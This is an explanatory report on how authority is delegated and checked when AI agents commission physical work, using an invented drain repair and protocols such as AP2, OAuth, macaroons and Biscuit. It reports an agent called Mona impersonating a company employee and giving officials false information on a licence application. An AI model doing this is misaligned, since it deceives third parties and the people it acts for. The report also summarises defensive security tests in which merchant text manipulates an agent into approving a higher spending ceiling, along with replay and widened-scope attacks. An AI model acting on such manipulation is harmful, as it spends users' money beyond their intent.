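# Authorization chains for AI agents that commission physical work

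## Who is in the chain and what each must be able to prove

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that plans and acts for someone by using tools such as e-mail, payment cards and booking services. Some of its actions can lead to physical work, as when it finds a firm and agrees a price, and the firm sends workers to do the job. The agent's authority to order this work comes only from the person or organisation that wants it done. The agent passes part of that authority to a contractor, who often passes part of it on again. A delegation chain, or authorization chain, is the sequence of grants that links whoever is acting now to the party that wanted the work.

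In ordinary subcontracting, a foreman who doubts an order for building work can call the office. An AI agent can place the same order at three in the morning with a firm that has never dealt with its owner, and a machine may start the work without a foreman. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework proposed at the AI company Google DeepMind, distinguishes delegating a task from splitting it up. Delegation also transfers authority and responsibility, so it raises the question of who answers for the result. People can delegate to AI systems, and AI systems can delegate to each other or to people. One repair job can involve all three.

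### An invented drain repair

In this invented example, the manager of a letting company tells its AI agent on Monday to have a drain repaired behind Building B in a business park. The work is to take place on Thursday between 08:00 and 16:00 and may cost at most €4,000. It needs a trench on the east side, no longer than 6 m and no deeper than 1.2 m. The agent hires a contractor, who books an autonomous excavator and a human attendant from another firm. The operator of the business park, not the letting company, controls the land. On Wednesday at 17:00, the manager moves the planned trench to the west side.

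| Party | In the drain repair | What it must be able to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Principal: the person or organisation that wants the work and from whom the authority comes | The letting company, through its manager | That the order is the company's own, and that this manager may place it |
| Agent: the AI system that plans and acts for the principal | The letting company's agent | That it acts for this company, and within which limits |
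| Provider: a firm, hired worker or robot operator that does the physical work | The contractor, and the firm that supplies the excavator | That its order descends from the company's order and stays inside it |
| Worker or robot on the spot | The attendant and the excavator | Which person and which machine they are, who sent them, and for which job |
| Site controller: whoever decides who and what may enter and work at a place | The business-park operator | That it has the say over this ground, and what exactly it has agreed to |

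Lawyers use "agent" for a human representative, and in that sense the manager is also an agent of the letting company. To avoid confusion, this report uses "legal agent" for a human representative and "agent" alone for the AI system.

Some people affected by the trench do not appear in the table. The tenants of Building B may lose their drains or their parking for a day, though they have granted no one any authority. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research up to August 2026, insist on separating three roles: the party that grants authority, the human operator who may approve or take over on that party's behalf, and the people who bear the consequences without having done either. They argue that this third group needs its own channels for notice, complaint and remedy.

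### Is the mandate valid, does the site agree, is this the machine?

Before digging starts, someone has to establish whether the letting company still wants this trench, whether the park operator allows it, and whether the excavator on site is the approved one. A different party is responsible for each answer.

The letting company, as principal, sets out what it wants in its mandate, a checkable record of what it allows, within what limits and until when. Only the company can change that record, and it can do so without involving anyone else in the chain.

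The letting company's authority cannot replace the park operator's consent, because the company cannot grant rights over land it does not control. A useful site permission specifies the work, the parties or machines allowed to do it, the area and the time.

The machine needs its own check because approval usually covers one particular machine. Suppose the excavator breaks down and its owner sends another. The mandate and site permission are still in order, but the replacement may be heavier, run different software or have a different operator, and nobody has agreed to it. A valid mandate, site permission or machine approval is not evidence of the other two.

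### The vocabulary of proof

Several of these proofs rest on ideas from computer security. Identity is who or what is acting. Authentication checks that a claimed identity is true, and authorization determines what that party may do. A credential, such as a passport, a trade licence or a secret key stored inside an excavator, is evidence that a party presents to back a claim about itself. A token is a small piece of data that a party presents to get access, often for a limited time, without repeating the whole login. Some tokens work for anyone who holds them, like a cinema ticket.

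A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. The same file always yields the same hash, and changing a single word, such as "east" to "west", yields a different one. If the hashing method is sound, nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. A digital signature is a value that the signer calculates from a text, usually from the text's hash, using a private key that only the signer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly this text.

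Authentication matters because anyone can put someone else's name on a form. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Mona, an agent that runs a café in Stockholm for the start-up Andon Labs, impersonated one of the company's employees when it applied for an alcohol licence. Mona said it did this because officials would give priority to a human. The company was real and presumably wanted the licence, but Mona gave the office false information about who was applying.

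A signature is a much better answer, but it can't show whether a manager has since changed their mind. The check uses only the text, the signature and the public key, which all stay the same, so if the Monday mandate passes on Monday, it also passes on Thursday.

### Thursday, 08:00

Suppose the park operator gave permission on Tuesday for a trench on the east side. On Wednesday evening the manager's change reaches the agent, which e-mails the contractor, but nobody there opens the message until Thursday afternoon.

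On Thursday morning an excavator digs the wrong trench, although every authorization for the work is valid. The attendant unloads the machine that the contractor booked, and its genuine key confirms its identity. The excavator firm has a genuine order from the contractor, and the contractor has one from the agent, which was entitled to place it. The chain starts with a mandate that carries the letting company's valid signature and runs until 16:00. The mandate's hash matches, so nobody has tampered with it. The park operator's permission is also genuine. The trench is on the east side, 6 m long and 1.2 m deep, and is dug on time and within budget.

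The excavator firm and the contractor acted on stale authority, which is a grant or instruction that someone still acts on after it has been changed or withdrawn or has expired. Nobody forged anything or exceeded the limits in the order they held. Better credential security would not have helped, because every credential was good. The two firms needed to know what had happened at 17:00 the day before.

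Delivering the message promptly would have solved only half of the problem. If the attendant had learned of the change at breakfast and moved the excavator to the west side, the letting company would have had the trench it wanted, but in ground that the park operator had never agreed to open. No trench is allowed anywhere behind Building B at 08:00 on Thursday, because the mandate now covers only the west side and the site's consent covers only the east. Although a chain of green ticks encourages this least of all, the attendant should leave the engine off and telephone someone.

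Tomašev and colleagues describe how this sort of error spreads. They borrow from organisation theory the "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. They argue that today's AI systems comply with any request that does not trip a safety filter, so in a chain from A to B to C, a small mismatch of intent can pass through every link, with each agent acting as "an unthinking router". They propose adding some friction, so that an agent stops and asks when a request is permissible on its face but ambiguous in context. This would not catch the error in the drain repair, because the stale order to dig on the east side is perfectly clear.

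### A verified actor and a permitted action

Proving who is acting does not prove that the act should go ahead. Butler makes this point in *The Agent Has Been Verified. Now Prove the Execution*, published in a trade publication for building automation, using the example of an agent that runs a large building's ventilation. The agent has current credentials and a role that permits it to move dampers and slow fans, and it calculates that less outdoor air would save energy. But if more people have since entered the building, or a technician has put a unit into a temporary service state, the adjustment is a mistake even though nothing about the agent has changed. Butler notes that building engineers have long worked this way with simpler equipment. A fan that receives a start command from a legitimate controller still waits for damper position and safety proofs.

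*A Verified Agent Can Still Be Wrong*, from the same publication, applies the argument to current standards work. BACnet Secure Connect, a standard for building networks, verifies a device's identity, and a new focus group at the International Telecommunication Union is taking up the same problem for AI agents. Neither addresses whether a particular action should happen at a given moment. Both articles are opinion pieces and offer no measurements, but one coherent example is enough to show that an agent can pass an identity check and still attempt an action that should not happen.

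Butler's example and the drain repair need different remedies. His ventilation agent still has its owner's full permission, but the building has changed, so fresh sensor readings would expose the mistake. In the drain repair, the ground behind Building B is the same as it was on Monday, but the permission has changed, and no sensor on an excavator can detect that a manager has changed a plan. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies the excavator's version of the problem in simulation, where a motion can be mechanically sound but no longer match what the operator approved.

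### Why a trench is unlike an online order

Mistakes in physical work are often harder to undo than mistaken purchases. If an agent orders the wrong printer paper, its owner can return it. If it commissions a trench by mistake, the contractor can refill the trench, but that costs more money and does not repair a cable cut during the digging. Zhu and Cai note that physical systems in general add wear, sensing errors and faulty movements to the ordinary mistakes of software, and that the consequences cannot always be reversed. Some digital acts are irreversible too. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on tasks that nobody can undo, and give only digital examples, such as a financial trade, a deleted database and a sent e-mail. Physical work involves a larger share of irreversible acts, and these can injure people nearby.

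Physical work often takes place on someone else's property or needs someone else's permission. Andon Labs could authorise its agent, Mona, to apply for outdoor seating, but permission for the seating itself had to come from the police. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account, in which Mona applied through an online police service and attached a sketch it had generated without ever having seen the street. The police sent the application back for revision, and it later succeeded. Willison, a software developer, objects that such experiments take up the time of people who never agreed to take part, and he wants a human to stay involved whenever an agent's outgoing actions affect others. That seems right for permits, at least while an agent may submit a drawing of a place it knows nothing about.

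The last difficulty is that the person or machine doing the work may be offline or unable to read a digital proof. An excavator that has lost its signal can still verify a signature if it carries the right public key, but it cannot find out whether the order has changed since its last contact. An attendant with a printed work sheet cannot verify a signature or make sense of a token, but can notice that the drain cover is on the other side of the building and call the contractor. An online shop rarely faces either situation, because the buyer and the server that checks the buyer's token are both online during the purchase.

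### How far agents commission such work today

Agents already hire people for physical work. The clearest documented case is a San Francisco shop that Andon Labs set up as a public experiment. The company gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's model Claude, $100,000 and a corporate credit card. Observer reports that Luna could not build shelves or paint walls, so it used the card and its web access to hire contractors through Yelp. It also recruited two full-time shop workers. Andon Labs formally employs them, so a human-run company has the legal duties of an employer.

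Luna's instructions were far looser than those for the drain. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), the only parameters were to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. Instructions this loose leave room for many mistakes that a spending cap and a genuine credit card don't prevent. Luna forgot to schedule staff for the opening day and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an entry in an international register of AI incidents, attributes the hiring attempt to a system error.

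The frequency of such commissions is harder to establish. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that a researcher at MIT examined 779 listings on RentAHuman, a marketplace built for agents that need people to do physical work. The poster was labelled as an agent or bot in 72 listings and as a human in 676, but the labels can't be verified from public data.

There is even less evidence for robots. A brief search of the web and the news found no documented case of an AI agent commissioning a robot from an outside firm. The search did not cover robot marketplaces or cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers, so a case may well exist there. Some related technology does exist. Zhu and Cai point to the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents exchange tasks. They also note Anthropic's preview, in August 2026,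 of a common driver layer that would let agents discover and operate programmable devices. They conclude that the two protocols help systems work together but do not establish trustworthy delegation. They find evidence that robots and automated laboratories can do particular jobs under bounded conditions, but none yet that they can work reliably unattended in the open world. The hired excavator is therefore an extrapolation for now, though the contractor in the drain repair has real counterparts.

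## Writing a mandate that others can check

The letting company's manager tells the agent, "Get the drain behind Building B fixed on Thursday, and keep it under four thousand." Nobody further down the chain could check an order against that instruction, because it leaves open which side of the building to work on, how deep anyone may dig, and whether the contractor may send another firm. To turn it into a mandate, the agent has to fill these gaps from earlier messages or by asking, show the manager the full text, and get their signature.

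Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for purchases by AI agents, defines this step for shopping. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires an agent that will buy something in its user's absence to repeat back what it thinks it should buy. The user then confirms, for instance with a fingerprint. The text appears on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model in between, so the agent cannot paraphrase what the user is about to sign. The specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, does not specify how the agent works out what the user wants, so reading that text is the user's main chance to catch a misunderstanding before signing.

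### The fields of a mandate

At a webinar on 11 November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, listed what every grant of authority should contain, according to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. It should name the principal, the actor who receives the authority and the grantor who gives it. It should also state what the actor may do and within what limits, whether someone else has to act with them, whether they may pass the authority on, and the grant's validity and status. She was speaking about government services, which increasingly receive applications from AI agents.

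Principal and grantor are separate fields because a company cannot sign anything itself. The letting company is the principal, and the manager who signs for it is the grantor. Validity, a pair of dates, is also separate from status, which is whether the grant is currently active, suspended or withdrawn.

The permitted acts need more care than they usually get. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies, notes that organisations can increasingly describe what an agent is able to do but often have no consistent way to decide what it may do. It recommends a written authorisation record for each deployment and says that an organisation must explicitly grant the power to make binding commitments. Permission to "arrange" a drain repair may or may not include permission to conclude a contract, and the contractor needs to know whether it does.

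The World Bank's list works well for renewing a trade licence, but a mandate to dig a trench should also specify the location. "The east side" could mean the east side of the building or of the drain cover. Coordinates are more exact, but only with a coordinate frame, which defines the starting point and the directions of the axes. "Twelve east, three north" is useless to an excavator operator who doesn't know the starting point, or who takes "north" to mean along the wall when the surveyor meant north on the map. The mandate should also include units, because a depth of 1.2 could mean 1.2 metres, which is reasonable for a trench, or 1.2 feet, which is only about 37 cm.

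A mandate for physical work also needs to list the permitted methods, because an excavator is more likely than a spade to damage a buried cable when digging the same hole. It needs separate fields for the hours of work and the mandate's period of validity, since the agent may have to place an order on Monday for digging that is allowed only on Thursday. A version number lets two people on the telephone quickly check whether they are reading the same text.

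Here is the drain mandate with all of this filled in:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title and version | Drain repair, Building B, version 1 (Monday) |
| Principal | The letting company |
| Grantor | The manager, under the company's record of who may order repairs |
| Actor | The company's AI agent, with its public key |
| Permitted acts | Collect quotes; conclude one contract for one repair; pay after completion |
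| Limits | Total cost at most €4,000; trench at most 6 m long and 1.2 m deep |
| Sole or joint action | The agent may act alone within the limits |
| Place | East side of Building B, inside a rectangle with four listed corners |
| Coordinate frame and units | Metres east and north, by the map, of the survey mark at the building's south-east corner; depth in metres below the present surface |
| Permitted methods | Excavator or hand tools; hand tools only within 0.5 m of a marked cable or pipe |
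| Hours of work | Thursday, 08:00 to 16:00, local time |
| Validity and status | From signature until Thursday, 16:00; active; the company's server gives the current status |
| Right to delegate | The agent may engage one contractor, who may hire a machine and its operator; nobody may widen a limit |
| Signature | The manager's, over every field above |

The rows on place, frame and method are extrapolated from the needs of this job and are not based on any published standard. Several entries also contain decisions the manager never stated, such as the rule about hand tools. The agent may propose these decisions, but the manager has to notice them on the screen.

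A person can read this table, but a computer needs something stricter. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, proposes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and compares each attempted action with a signed mandate. The name comes from the mandate contract in Italian civil law, and Racioppi wants lawyers as well as engineers to be able to read the result. He defines a mandate as

M = (id, P, A, Σ, Γ, V, D, σ)

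where P is the principal, A the agent, Γ the conditions on the circumstances (time of day, for example), V the validity period, D the policy on delegation and σ the principal's signature over everything else. Σ is a set of grants, each of the form g = (τ, Π, κ, q). Here τ is a tool that the agent may use, Π a list of tests on the details of the request, κ the degree of human oversight and q a quota, such as total spending.

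For the drain, τ might be "place a repair order", with the tests side = east, length ≤ 6, depth ≤ 1.2 and price ≤ 4,000, and a quota of one order. If every condition holds, the program lets the order through when κ is "auto" and holds it for a human to confirm when κ is "confirm". It blocks everything else, including any action the mandate does not mention. No language model takes part in the decision. Racioppi allows only simple tests, such as equality, list membership or a numeric range, so that each can have a one-line explanation.

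An order for a west-side trench would fail the constraint side = east. An order with a depth of 1.2 feet would pass unless someone had added a test for the unit. The language cannot express "Repair the drain competently", and Racioppi accepts this, writing that constraints bound "*authority*, not *judgment*". The system he describes is still under construction, and he has no results yet.

### What the manager's signature leaves open

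Before the manager can sign, software has to put the mandate into one fixed form, because "6 m" and "6.0 m" are the same length but produce different hashes. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a design for payments, therefore prescribes field names, number and currency formats, time formats, the treatment of empty fields and the version of the form. The contractor's software can then rebuild the exact text the manager signed and check the signature against it.

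A valid signature does not prove that the text matches what the manager wanted. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, showed this with AP2 on a test system they built because they found no complete public deployment to examine. In one test, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. The merchant claims in its sales terms that checkout may require some headroom, and a weakened check inside the agent lets the claim pass. The user then approves a mandate with a ceiling of $80 and no restriction on who receives the money, and the merchant charges $80. Nobody forged a signature, and the approval screen displayed the higher ceiling.

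Aviv and colleagues recommend that a merchant's text may report a price but never raise a limit, and that the screen should show the exact maximum and point out any missing restriction. For the drain, if a contractor's quote mentions 8 m "for access", the 6 m in the mandate must stay unchanged until the manager decides otherwise. Pointing out missing restrictions is especially important because a manager is more likely to notice a wrong number than a missing line. If the agent leaves out the permitted methods, the mandate still looks complete but allows any method.

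A signature also doesn't prove that the manager had the power to order the work. The World Bank calls the legal basis for acting on someone's behalf "representation" and treats it separately from the mandate. A manager with a valid signing key may have authority only over repairs up to €2,000, or may have lost that authority last week.

Blackburn and colleagues address this gap with a versioned organisational record of who may act for the company, for which purposes, up to what amount and with whose co-signature. When someone proposes a payment, the system checks the current version of the record as well as the signature. If the letting company had withdrawn the manager's purchasing authority on Tuesday, the Monday signature would still verify, but the payment would fail the check against the record.

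In one worked example, a finance director, Jane, may approve payments of up to $100,000 but needs a second approver above $25,000. She lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud suppliers up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. For each payment, the system fixes the exact transaction, hashes it, checks the record, and sets the money aside. It issues a credential only after these steps, and the credential works once, only for that transaction, and expires within seconds or minutes. Before using up the credential, the software at the payment boundary recomputes the hash from the actual payment instruction. If someone has changed the recipient's bank account in the meantime, the hashes differ and the payment stops.

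Setting the money aside first prevents simultaneous payments from exceeding the monthly allowance. Suppose $5,000 remains and the agent submits two payments of $4,000 at the same moment. If both checks read the same balance, both payments pass. With a reservation, the first payment reduces the balance to $1,000, so the second fails.

A spending limit does not prevent duplicate work, however. If the agent books a contractor for €1,900, gets no reply, and books another at the same price, both orders together stay under €4,000, but two crews arrive to dig the same trench. Blackburn and colleagues address the equivalent problem in payments by requiring the system to find out what happened after a timeout before it tries again. A mandate for physical work should also limit the number of jobs, which is why the drain mandate allows "one contract for one repair".

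The five authors are executives of ChainIT, the company behind the protocol, and they report no trial of it. They list failures it would not prevent. For example, a properly authorised person could fall for a false invoice, or an official record could be late or wrong. If the letting company takes a week to record that the manager may no longer make purchases, the system will keep confirming the manager's authority to buy during that week.

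### Authority to pay and authority to dig

AP2, the most developed of these mandate formats, splits the authorization for a purchase into two mandates. The Checkout Mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy these particular goods. The Payment Mandate proves that the agent may pay for them, and it goes to the firm that supplies the payment credential, the merchant's payment processor and, if there is one, the card network.

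Both exist in an open and a closed form. A closed mandate covers one finished purchase, and a user who is present signs it directly. A user who will be away instead signs open mandates, which contain conditions and the agent's public key. The agent later signs the closed mandates with its own key, and the recipients check them against the user's conditions. The merchant signs the basket beforehand, and both closed mandates contain the hash of that signed basket, so nobody can attach the payment to a different one. A merchant who is unsure whether the goods are what the user wants can require the user to return to confirm.

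*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study from eBay, describes two weaknesses in the first version. A replay is the reuse of a valid mandate before it expires, which can happen without an attacker if an agent retries after a slow response. In a context-binding failure, a mandate for one merchant or task works for another. For the letting company, a replay would mean a second trench, and a context-binding failure would mean a trench behind Building D.

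Lan and colleagues propose a verifier that compares a hash of the task, agent, merchant and scope with the one in the mandate, and accepts each mandate's one-time number only once. It stopped all the simulated attacks, while a verifier that checked only signature and expiry stopped none. The simpler verifier's failure follows almost directly from the set-up, because it had no test for reuse. The more useful result is that neither of the proposed checks was enough on its own.

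According to Aviv and colleagues, AP2's second version, from April 2026, added defences against replay. They still list mandate reuse among 48 threats, but they rate it "medium" in their worked examples, even before counting any protection a particular deployment adds. The eight threats they rate "high" include manipulation of the text before anyone signs it, as in the camera example.

Even if AP2 worked perfectly, it would cover only the commercial side of the drain repair. The contractor could present its offer as a basket containing "trench, east side, 6 m", and the hash would later prove which trench the letting company bought. Developers could also write a condition for depth, since AP2 lets them define new kinds. But AP2's checks end when the payment side accepts the payment and the merchant accepts the order, and neither can consent to digging in the park operator's ground. The specification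 also leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another for later, and it has no role for the excavator firm, which is two steps down the chain.

### Three ways to check a grant

Someone who receives an order has to check the grant behind it, and Eichholtzer described three ways to do so. A service can hold the authorisation record itself, query an authoritative outside source, or accept a portable document with a digital signature. Her example of a query is Finland's Suomi.fi e-Authorizations, which online services use to check in real time whether someone may act for another person or organisation. She compared the portable document to a sealed letter of authority, which the recipient can check without a connection.

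| Way to check | In the drain repair | Does Wednesday's change show? | Without a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service holds the record | The contractor keeps the mandate in its own customer system | Only after someone updates the contractor's copy | Works where the copy is at hand |
| The service queries an authoritative source | The contractor asks the letting company's server | Yes, once the manager has entered it there | Fails |
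| The service accepts a signed document | The attendant's tablet verifies the signed mandate | No | Works |

Of the three, only the query would have exposed the change without someone first sending the contractor a message, but someone has to run the service that answers it. Finland runs its service for the whole country, but no national register is likely to list a €4,000 drain repair. The letting company would have to run a server that answers at eight in the morning, and the contractor would need to know that the server really is the letting company's. For the drain, it seems best to combine the signed document for the terms with a query for their current status. If the excavator has no signal, the attendant can make the query by telephone.

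Eichholtzer also rated how well existing infrastructure answers the questions behind such a check, again with government services in mind. She rated it "strong" for using a national ID system to authenticate the person who approves an action. This fits her earlier finding, in *Making Digital Credentials Work for Everyone* (Eichholtzer, 2026), that 89 countries offer advanced online IDs for remote transactions. She rated the infrastructure "partial" for establishing on whose behalf an agent acts and "weak" for proving that someone may represent a company, which often rests on administrative records alone. Her entry for confirming that a specific action falls within the agent's authority was "to be built".

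These ratings are one specialist's judgments, but they agree with the technical papers. For the drain repair, they imply that the contractor could probably confirm who the manager is, would struggle to confirm that the manager may commit the letting company, and has no public system for checking whether this trench falls within the agent's authority. Work on this gap has begun. The International Telecommunication Union's focus group on identity for humans and AI agents is collecting use cases from governments, though it can pass proposals to standards bodies but cannot issue binding standards. The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI* describes an extension to a widely used login standard that would express authority to act on someone else's behalf, including for AI systems.

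### How narrow a mandate should be

Every limit in the drain mandate is also a possible reason to interrupt the manager. The contractor may quote €4,150, find the break 6.4 m along the pipe, or want to start at half past seven. Each request for approval is sensible, but a manager with forty buildings may receive dozens in a week. People who have confirmed many harmless requests can develop approval fatigue and start to confirm without reading. The manager may then sign a request that moves the trench to the wrong side.

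The designs all try to limit how often a human is asked for approval. Blackburn and colleagues argue that asking a human to confirm every transaction would defeat the purpose of delegating. Their agent acts alone within set bounds and asks only when it would cross one, for instance by paying a new payee or a higher amount. Each approval covers only that transaction and leaves the bounds unchanged. Eichholtzer wants humans to confirm high-risk acts on screens written in plain language. Racioppi's program would show the approver the relevant clause of the mandate beside the concrete request. He plans to measure how long people take to confirm and how often they abandon a request, because he reasons that oversight is only nominal if operators bypass it. Those figures do not exist yet, so they cannot be used to estimate how many requests a manager can handle before attention fails.

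Until they do, it seems sensible to set each limit according to how much harm a mistake would do. The manager could have allowed €4,400 on Monday and avoided a call, since spending an extra €150 is only a nuisance. But digging an extra metre of trench may hit a cable, so the place, depth and method should stay tightly specified, even if that means a call on the day. Loose instructions like those Luna received for its shop avoid calls altogether, but only because they leave nearly every decision to the agent.

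The request also has to reach someone with the authority to grant it. Blackburn and colleagues insist that an approval cannot make up for missing authority, and on a building site this often means asking two people. The manager can approve another €150 alone, but moving the trench also requires the park operator's agreement.

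## Passing limited authority to other agents and contractors

The letting company's mandate names its AI agent as the actor, but the agent cannot dig a trench itself, so it has to grant authority to the contractor, who in turn has to grant authority to the excavator firm. Attenuation is the rule that each new grant may narrow the authority it comes from but never widen it. If the mandate allows a trench 6 m long, the agent may order one of 5 m but not 7 m.

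### Four grants for one trench

For the drain repair, a chain that follows this rule could look like this:

| Grant | From | To | What it allows | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Letting company | Agent | One repair for at most €4,000, with an east-side trench up to 6 m long and 1.2 m deep | Thursday, 16:00 |
| 1 | Agent | Contractor | The same repair for at most €3,600 | Thursday, 16:00 |
| 2 | Contractor | Excavator firm | Digging the trench, within the same dimensions | Thursday, 14:00 |
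| 3 | Excavator firm | One excavator with its attendant | Digging the trench, within the same dimensions | Thursday, 14:00 |

The contractor pays the excavator firm out of its own fee, so grant 2 contains no right to spend the letting company's money.

To make grant 1, the agent writes the narrower terms, adds the contractor's public key and a hash of grant 0, and signs all of it with its private key. It doesn't need the manager or the company's server to do this. The contractor receives both grants and adds grant 2 in the same way. The order that reaches the excavator therefore has four signatures, one from each party that passed authority on.

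In symbols, let g₀, g₁, …, gₙ be the grants in a chain. Sᵢ is the set of actions that gᵢ allows, tᵢ is its expiry time, and d is the number of further grants that the principal permits. The chain is valid only if

Sᵢ ⊆ Sᵢ₋₁ and tᵢ ≤ tᵢ₋₁ for every i from 1 to n, and n ≤ d.

The drain repair needs d = 3. With d = 1, the agent could engage the contractor, but the contractor could not bring in anyone else.

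Software can compare two scopes only if each field has a defined direction that counts as narrower. A delegated scope may lower a maximum or shorten a list of permitted methods, but it may not lower a minimum, such as the distance an excavator must keep from a cable. *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents* (Hassan, 2026), a draft for delegation between organisations, provides for "floor conditions" that each link in the chain may keep or tighten. Free text has no such direction, so a person has to decide whether "make good the surface" is narrower than "restore the car park".

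The rule forbids an agent from passing on more authority than it holds, but lets it pass on all of it. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes a token format because agents often do this. In a message asking other engineers for review, Niyikiza describes agents that receive authority for a whole session and pass it unchanged to every tool call and sub-agent. An agent that gave the contractor the full €4,000 would not break the rule, but it would have nothing left for unexpected costs.

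### Checking every link

Whoever receives a chain needs the principal's public key, the correct time and a description of the action that the presenter wants to take. The check then runs as follows, and any failure means rejection:

1. Verify the signature on grant 0 with the principal's public key. This key must come from a source other than the chain itself.
2. For each later grant, verify that the recipient named in the previous grant signed it, and that it contains the previous grant's hash.
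3. Compare each grant's scope with its parent's, field by field. Reject any wider field and any condition that the software does not understand.
4. Check that no grant expires later than its parent and that the last one is still running.
5. Count the grants after grant 0 and compare the number with the permitted depth.
6. Send the presenter a fresh random number and check that it can sign this number with the private key that matches the last grant.
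7. Check that the requested action falls within the last grant's scope.

Suppose the contractor writes 8 m into its grant and the excavator firm writes 7 m into the next. A check of only the last link would pass, because 7 is less than 8, so Hassan requires the verifier to check every link. *ZTIP* (2026), another draft, points out that tokens issued separately for each step show only that the recipient trusted the party immediately before it.

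The random number in step 6 matters because narrowing a grant leaves the wider one intact. The contractor has to receive grant 0 to prove where its authority comes from, and grant 0 still permits €4,000. If anyone holding grant 0 could use it, the contractor could present it alone and ignore the €3,600 limit. But grant 0 contains the agent's public key, and the contractor doesn't have the matching private key, so it can't use grant 0 on its own.

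On Thursday at 08:00, the chain for the east-side trench passes all seven steps, because no step requires asking the letting company whether it still authorizes the work. The September 2026 version of *Agent Delegation Chain*, which specifies a similar offline check, also uses status lists, in which an issuer publishes which tokens are still valid. Such a list helps only if someone updates it and the verifier can reach it.

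### OAuth tokens

The designs for such chains come from software, where the last party is usually a program calling a tool. Tests of these designs involve digital agents, so applying them to a building site is an extrapolation.

OAuth is the framework behind the screens that ask users to let an app use part of their account with another service. When the user agrees, the service's authorization server issues a token with a limited scope, so the app never sees the password. In 2025, South and co-authors proposed extending this approach to AI agents. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes such proposals as linking users, agents and permission scopes through identity protocols.

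Two existing OAuth extensions already provide part of what is needed to delegate limited authority, according to the Biometric Update opinion piece *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. With Token Exchange, an agent can act for someone under its own name, and the token identifies both of them. With Rich Authorization Requests, a token can authorize one action on one resource instead of granting a broad permission.

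Two designers of rival systems disagree about how much of the chain such a token shows. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, writes that exchanging a token leaves no record of the original chain. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, notes that the standard allows the names of successive actors to nest inside each other. The token can therefore hold a history, but the authorization server writes it. The excavator firm would see the contractor's name without the contractor's signature and would have to trust the server's record.

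In standard OAuth, only the server can narrow a token, so an offline agent cannot do it. Prakash also objects that each organisation needs its own server, which will not accept another organisation's tokens unless the two have linked their systems beforehand. A large company might do this with a regular supplier, but hardly anyone would for a €4,000 drain repair. Prakash still considers OAuth the better choice within a single organisation because it is mature and engineers understand its security well.

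### Macaroons, Biscuit and the Agent Identity Protocol

A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add conditions, called caveats, without asking the issuer. It relies on a keyed hash, H, a fingerprint that depends on both a text and a secret key. The issuer starts with a secret key k and an identifier m for the token. With caveats c₁ and c₂, the calculation runs

σ₀ = H(k, m), σ₁ = H(σ₀, c₁), σ₂ = H(σ₁, c₂).

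Each result is the key for the next step, and the holder passes on only the latest result with the identifier and the caveats. If the agent adds "at most €3,600" as c₁, the contractor receives σ₁ and can add a further caveat. To remove the price limit, the contractor would need σ₀, which cannot feasibly be computed from σ₁. Anyone who knows k can check the token by repeating the whole calculation.

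Verifying a macaroon requires the key k, and anyone who knows k can also make new tokens, so Prakash calls every verifier a potential forger. If the attendant's tablet could check the letting company's macaroons, a thief who extracted the key from it could write orders in the company's name. Tomašev and colleagues based the delegation tokens in their framework on macaroons, but Prakash notes that they have published no implementation.

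Biscuit, a newer token format, replaces the shared secret with digital signatures. Each holder appends a signed block of restrictions, and anyone with the public key can check the blocks but not forge them. The verifier evaluates all blocks together, so a later block cannot cancel an earlier limit. But Biscuit does not define how the verifier determines who owns a public key.

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds on Biscuit and fills that gap. An organisation publishes its agent's public key at a web address under its own domain name, while a short-lived helper agent can use its public key as its name. In one example, an orchestrating agent with a $5.00 budget gives a research agent $0.50 and permission to search and browse. The research agent then gives a helper $0.10 and permission only to search. Every delegation must include a reason, and the agent that finishes the task can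 append a report of the result and its cost, which nobody else confirms by default.

Prakash's measurements suggest that the added computation is no obstacle. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain of five delegations took less than a millisecond. In ten runs in which one agent delegated a task to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP took 2.35 milliseconds of about 2.75 seconds.

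Prakash also tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, including widened scopes, expired tokens and altered text. AIP rejected all 600 attempts. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds but allowed delegation beyond the permitted depth and delegation without a stated reason. They have no rule about either, which makes the result less impressive. The checks are deterministic, so repeating the same attack adds little evidence. The tests are useful evidence that the software enforces its own rules, but Prakash designed both the protocol and the attacks.

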